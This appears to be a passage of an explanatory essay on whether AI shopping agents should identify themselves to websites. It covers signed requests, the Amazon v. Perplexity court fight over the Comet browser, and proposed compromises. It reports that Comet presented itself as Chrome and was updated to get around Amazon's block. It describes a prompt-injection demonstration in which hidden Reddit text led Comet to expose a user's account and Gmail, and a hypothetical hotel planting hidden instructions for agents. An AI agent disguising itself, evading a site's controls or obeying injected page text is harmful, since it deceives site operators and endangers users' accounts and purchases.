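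3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature against it.
4. If they match, the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key, and the site can decide whether to admit it.

A valid signature doesn't show whom the agent is working for or whether it will behave well. A missing signature shows even less, because the visitor could be a person or an agent whose maker doesn't sign, so optional signatures have the same weakness as optional marker lamps.

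Signing is also awkward for an agent that runs inside the user's own browser. If every copy of the browser contained the private key, someone could extract it and sign other requests. The company could sign each request on its servers instead, but it would learn more about what its users do online.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is still developing Web Bot Auth into a standard. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) sets out the header and the format for publishing keys. The working group approved the first version as its own draft on 1 September, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The group seems to have missed its target of 30 April 2026 for submitting finished specifications, a date given in a personal blog's explainer, *web-bot-auth*.

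OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests, and Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, checks such signatures. The same blog reports that Cloudflare recommends that signatures expire after about a minute but doesn't check the one-time numbers that would stop someone from resending a captured request within that minute. It also lists an Amazon employee as a co-author of a related draft.

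### How Amazon and Perplexity ended up in court

The dispute began before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which could make returns difficult. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop, and not to use agents in Amazon's store until the companies had reached terms.

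In August 2025, Amazon noticed that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity refused to make its agent do so. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, explains that the identifying string Amazon wanted would have let Amazon block the agent as well as recognise it. Amazon then introduced a technical block, and Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

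Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping for someone. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute.

On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission to enter customers' accounts, even if the customers had agreed. But the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

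The appeal depended on how Comet works. When a user asks Comet's Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The user's browser then sends the requests to Amazon. Perplexity argued that its agent acted no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

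The Ninth Circuit largely agreed on 4 August and cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the word refers to a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user had therefore accessed Amazon with the tool's help, and Perplexity probably hadn't accessed it. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make people criminals for using an AI browser.

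On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, 2026). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). There seems to have been no further ruling by early December.

### What the court left open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking statutes, not whether Comet has to identify itself. In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here a server) among the claims that remain.

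Websites can win claims for breach of their user agreements. In 2022, the data company hiQ won an important Ninth Circuit ruling against LinkedIn under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

However, contract claims may affect the wrong people. Amazon's customers have agreed to its Conditions of Use, so a customer who sends an agent to the site may be the one in breach. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that people would risk legal trouble if they had to check for permission before visiting each site. He also asks why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon has stated so clearly.

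The ruling may not protect agents built differently. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that a company might count as accessing a site if it had more control over its agent or if its own servers contacted the site directly. This gives developers a reason to route everything through the user's computer. Sites have the most difficulty distinguishing an agent from its user there, because the two can share a browser, a login and an internet connection.

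On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's servers directly, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

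### Why sites want to know

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which have to deal with restaurants on those terms. Someone could accept that agents should identify themselves without accepting that Amazon may then refuse them.

A site's reasons for wanting identification vary in strength:

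- *Load.* A person might open six pages to choose a kettle, while an agent could open 60 in a minute. But a site can limit how fast any visitor loads pages without knowing what the visitor is.
- *Advertising.* Suppose a seller pays 50 cents a click for a sponsored listing and gets 2,000 clicks, a tenth of them from agents. The seller has paid $100 for clicks by software that may ignore advertising. To exclude those clicks from the bill, the site has to know which they were.
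- *Fraud.* A thief with a stolen password won't label their agent. Identification helps only if nearly all honest agents identify themselves, because the site can then treat unlabelled automation as suspicious.
- *Security.* If a site knows that an agent is shopping, it can ask the customer to confirm an unusual purchase.

The security worry is justified because agents are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page that the agent reads. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing such instructions. The attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and obtained email from their Gmail.

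But a label wouldn't have prevented that attack, and according to the blog, prompt injection alone probably doesn't explain the lawsuit. Ordinary browsers also have serious security flaws, and Amazon doesn't seem to sue their makers. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing too, according to Cooley.

Amazon also says that agents make shopping worse. Kaba complains that Comet may not choose the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Those are reasons for a customer to avoid Comet, but they hardly entitle Amazon to decide for the customer.

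### Why agents might stay silent

Agent makers argue that software acting for a person should have that person's access. An executive's assistant may log in to the executive's account and order a kettle without telling Amazon who is typing. Educated Guesswork describes agents as a way to give ordinary people similar help. On this view, a browser is the user's agent, and a site has no more right to forbid an AI assistant than to forbid a screen reader.

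The comparison with a human assistant is incomplete, because one company's software may act for millions of people rather than one employer. A flaw in a popular agent could affect all its users in the same afternoon. Amazon would then need to know quickly which orders to check, which is a good argument for agents identifying themselves, though not for banning them.

Competition gives agent makers a stronger reason not to identify their agents. Amazon sells advertising on its search pages, and an agent can skip sponsored products and rank the rest by what its user wants. Amazon also has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" people with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon disputes this, but whatever its motives, it could use the identifying string it asked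 for to block a rival as easily as to check for fraud.

EFF supported Perplexity for similar reasons. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, filed for EFF, Mozilla and three other organisations, McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026) argue that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would give companies "veto power" over how people use public information on their sites. They explain that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, and the judges said EFF's account described the system "most clearly". After the ruling, EFF wrote that big companies too often use the CFAA "to bully upstarts".

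EFF's objection to using a criminal anti-hacking law to control browsers is compatible with a duty to identify. Someone could agree with EFF and still think that Comet shouldn't call itself Chrome. The brief is more persuasive about viewing products than about buying them, because anyone can view most of Amazon's product pages without logging in, but an agent that places an order is using a password-protected account.

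Researchers and journalists have a separate reason to avoid identifying their tools. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes another brief, filed with the American Civil Liberties Union, which warns that Amazon's reading would discourage public-interest journalism and research. McSherry and colleagues cite ProPublica's 2016 investigation of Amazon's shopping algorithm and a field experiment on racial discrimination in online rentals. If investigators' tools had to announce themselves, a company could show the investigators fairer results than it shows everyone else. A general duty to identify would therefore need an exception for researchers and journalists.

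Calling an agent "Chrome" is harder to defend than leaving it unlabelled. The label is partly true, because Perplexity's Comet browser is built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and browsers often borrow each other's names. But Perplexity kept using it after Amazon asked directly which visitors were agents. People who think a machine should answer truthfully when asked could reasonably apply that rule to how an agent identifies itself to a website.

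### How sites treat agents that identify themselves

Amazon's treatment of shopping agents shows why an agent maker might hesitate to identify its agent. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describes how Amazon added ChatGPT-User to its robots.txt file in November 2025. Amazon could ask OpenAI's agent to stay away this way because the agent had its own name. Comet was also shopping on Amazon but identified itself as Chrome, and Amazon needed lawyers to pursue it.

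By contrast, Walmart and eBay had made no changes to block AI bots, according to a review of their robots.txt files by the trade publication Modern Retail, cited by Digiday. An agent that identifies itself may therefore lose access to one very large shop but keep it at others.

Staying anonymous doesn't guarantee access either. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon told users in a pop-up that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse can't see passwords, but it didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the block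 in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

Suppose that 30% of sites would block an agent that identified itself, but only 10% would detect and block one that didn't. If a block does the same harm either way, the agent's maker does better by not identifying it. Sites could change this by punishing concealment, but the penalty would have to harm the maker more than three times as much as an ordinary block. The most obvious penalty, closing the customer's account, would mainly hurt the customer, who may not know how their agent identifies itself.

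Sites could let identified agents in but treat them differently from human visitors. They already show different content to different browsers, and they could vary prices too. A site might charge more if it takes an agent's visit as a sign that the customer is too busy to shop around, or less if it thinks the agent is comparing 20 shops.

Researchers could test whether a site prices signed requests differently by sending pairs of requests from similar accounts at the same moment, one signed and one unsigned. If 300 pairs showed no difference in price, they could be about 95% confident that the site was pricing fewer than 1% of such visits differently. They would also need to send pairs of identical requests to measure how often prices vary for other reasons.

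Identification could also make agents easier to manipulate, much as a self-driving car may be easier to cut in front of if it is marked as one. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a hotel that wants to sell expensive rooms. When an agent looks for the cheapest room, the hotel could use hidden text on the page to tell it that the user has changed their mind and wants a big suite. But the blog notes that a dishonest hotel could also lie to a human customer about its rooms.

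The hotel takes a risk by hiding such text on a page that everyone loads, because a guest or a journalist might find it. If agents identify themselves, the hotel can send the text only to them, and an investigator using an ordinary browser would get a page without it. On a booking site with many hotels, one owner might put instructions in a photo to steer agents away from competitors. Identification doesn't help that owner much unless the booking site shares which visitors are agents. An honest booking site could use that information to warn the agent or check the photos.

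### Identifying the agent without handing over a veto

The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which academic researchers documented 30 prominent agents, found that most didn't tell users or third parties by default that they were AI. Some were designed to pass for human visitors. The index predates Muse, but Amazon's complaint suggests that Muse fits the pattern.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a technical compromise in which a site can separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit how much they do, but can't tie a request to a specific sender. This would help sites manage load and make it harder for them to single out a rival's agents. It would be less useful after a faulty agent had placed thousands of wrong orders, because the site would want to know whose agent it was.

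A legal compromise would require agents to identify themselves when they log in or buy something, and would bar dominant sites from refusing an agent just because it belongs to a competitor. Agents that only read public pages could remain anonymous, which would also protect most journalists and researchers. But a site can nearly always give another reason for refusing an agent. Amazon objects to Muse on security grounds, and a regulator would have to judge whether that was the real reason.

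Neither compromise would do much for the people who receive an agent's messages. Someone who gets an email from one of OpenAI's dots may not have a website, so the message itself has to identify the agent.
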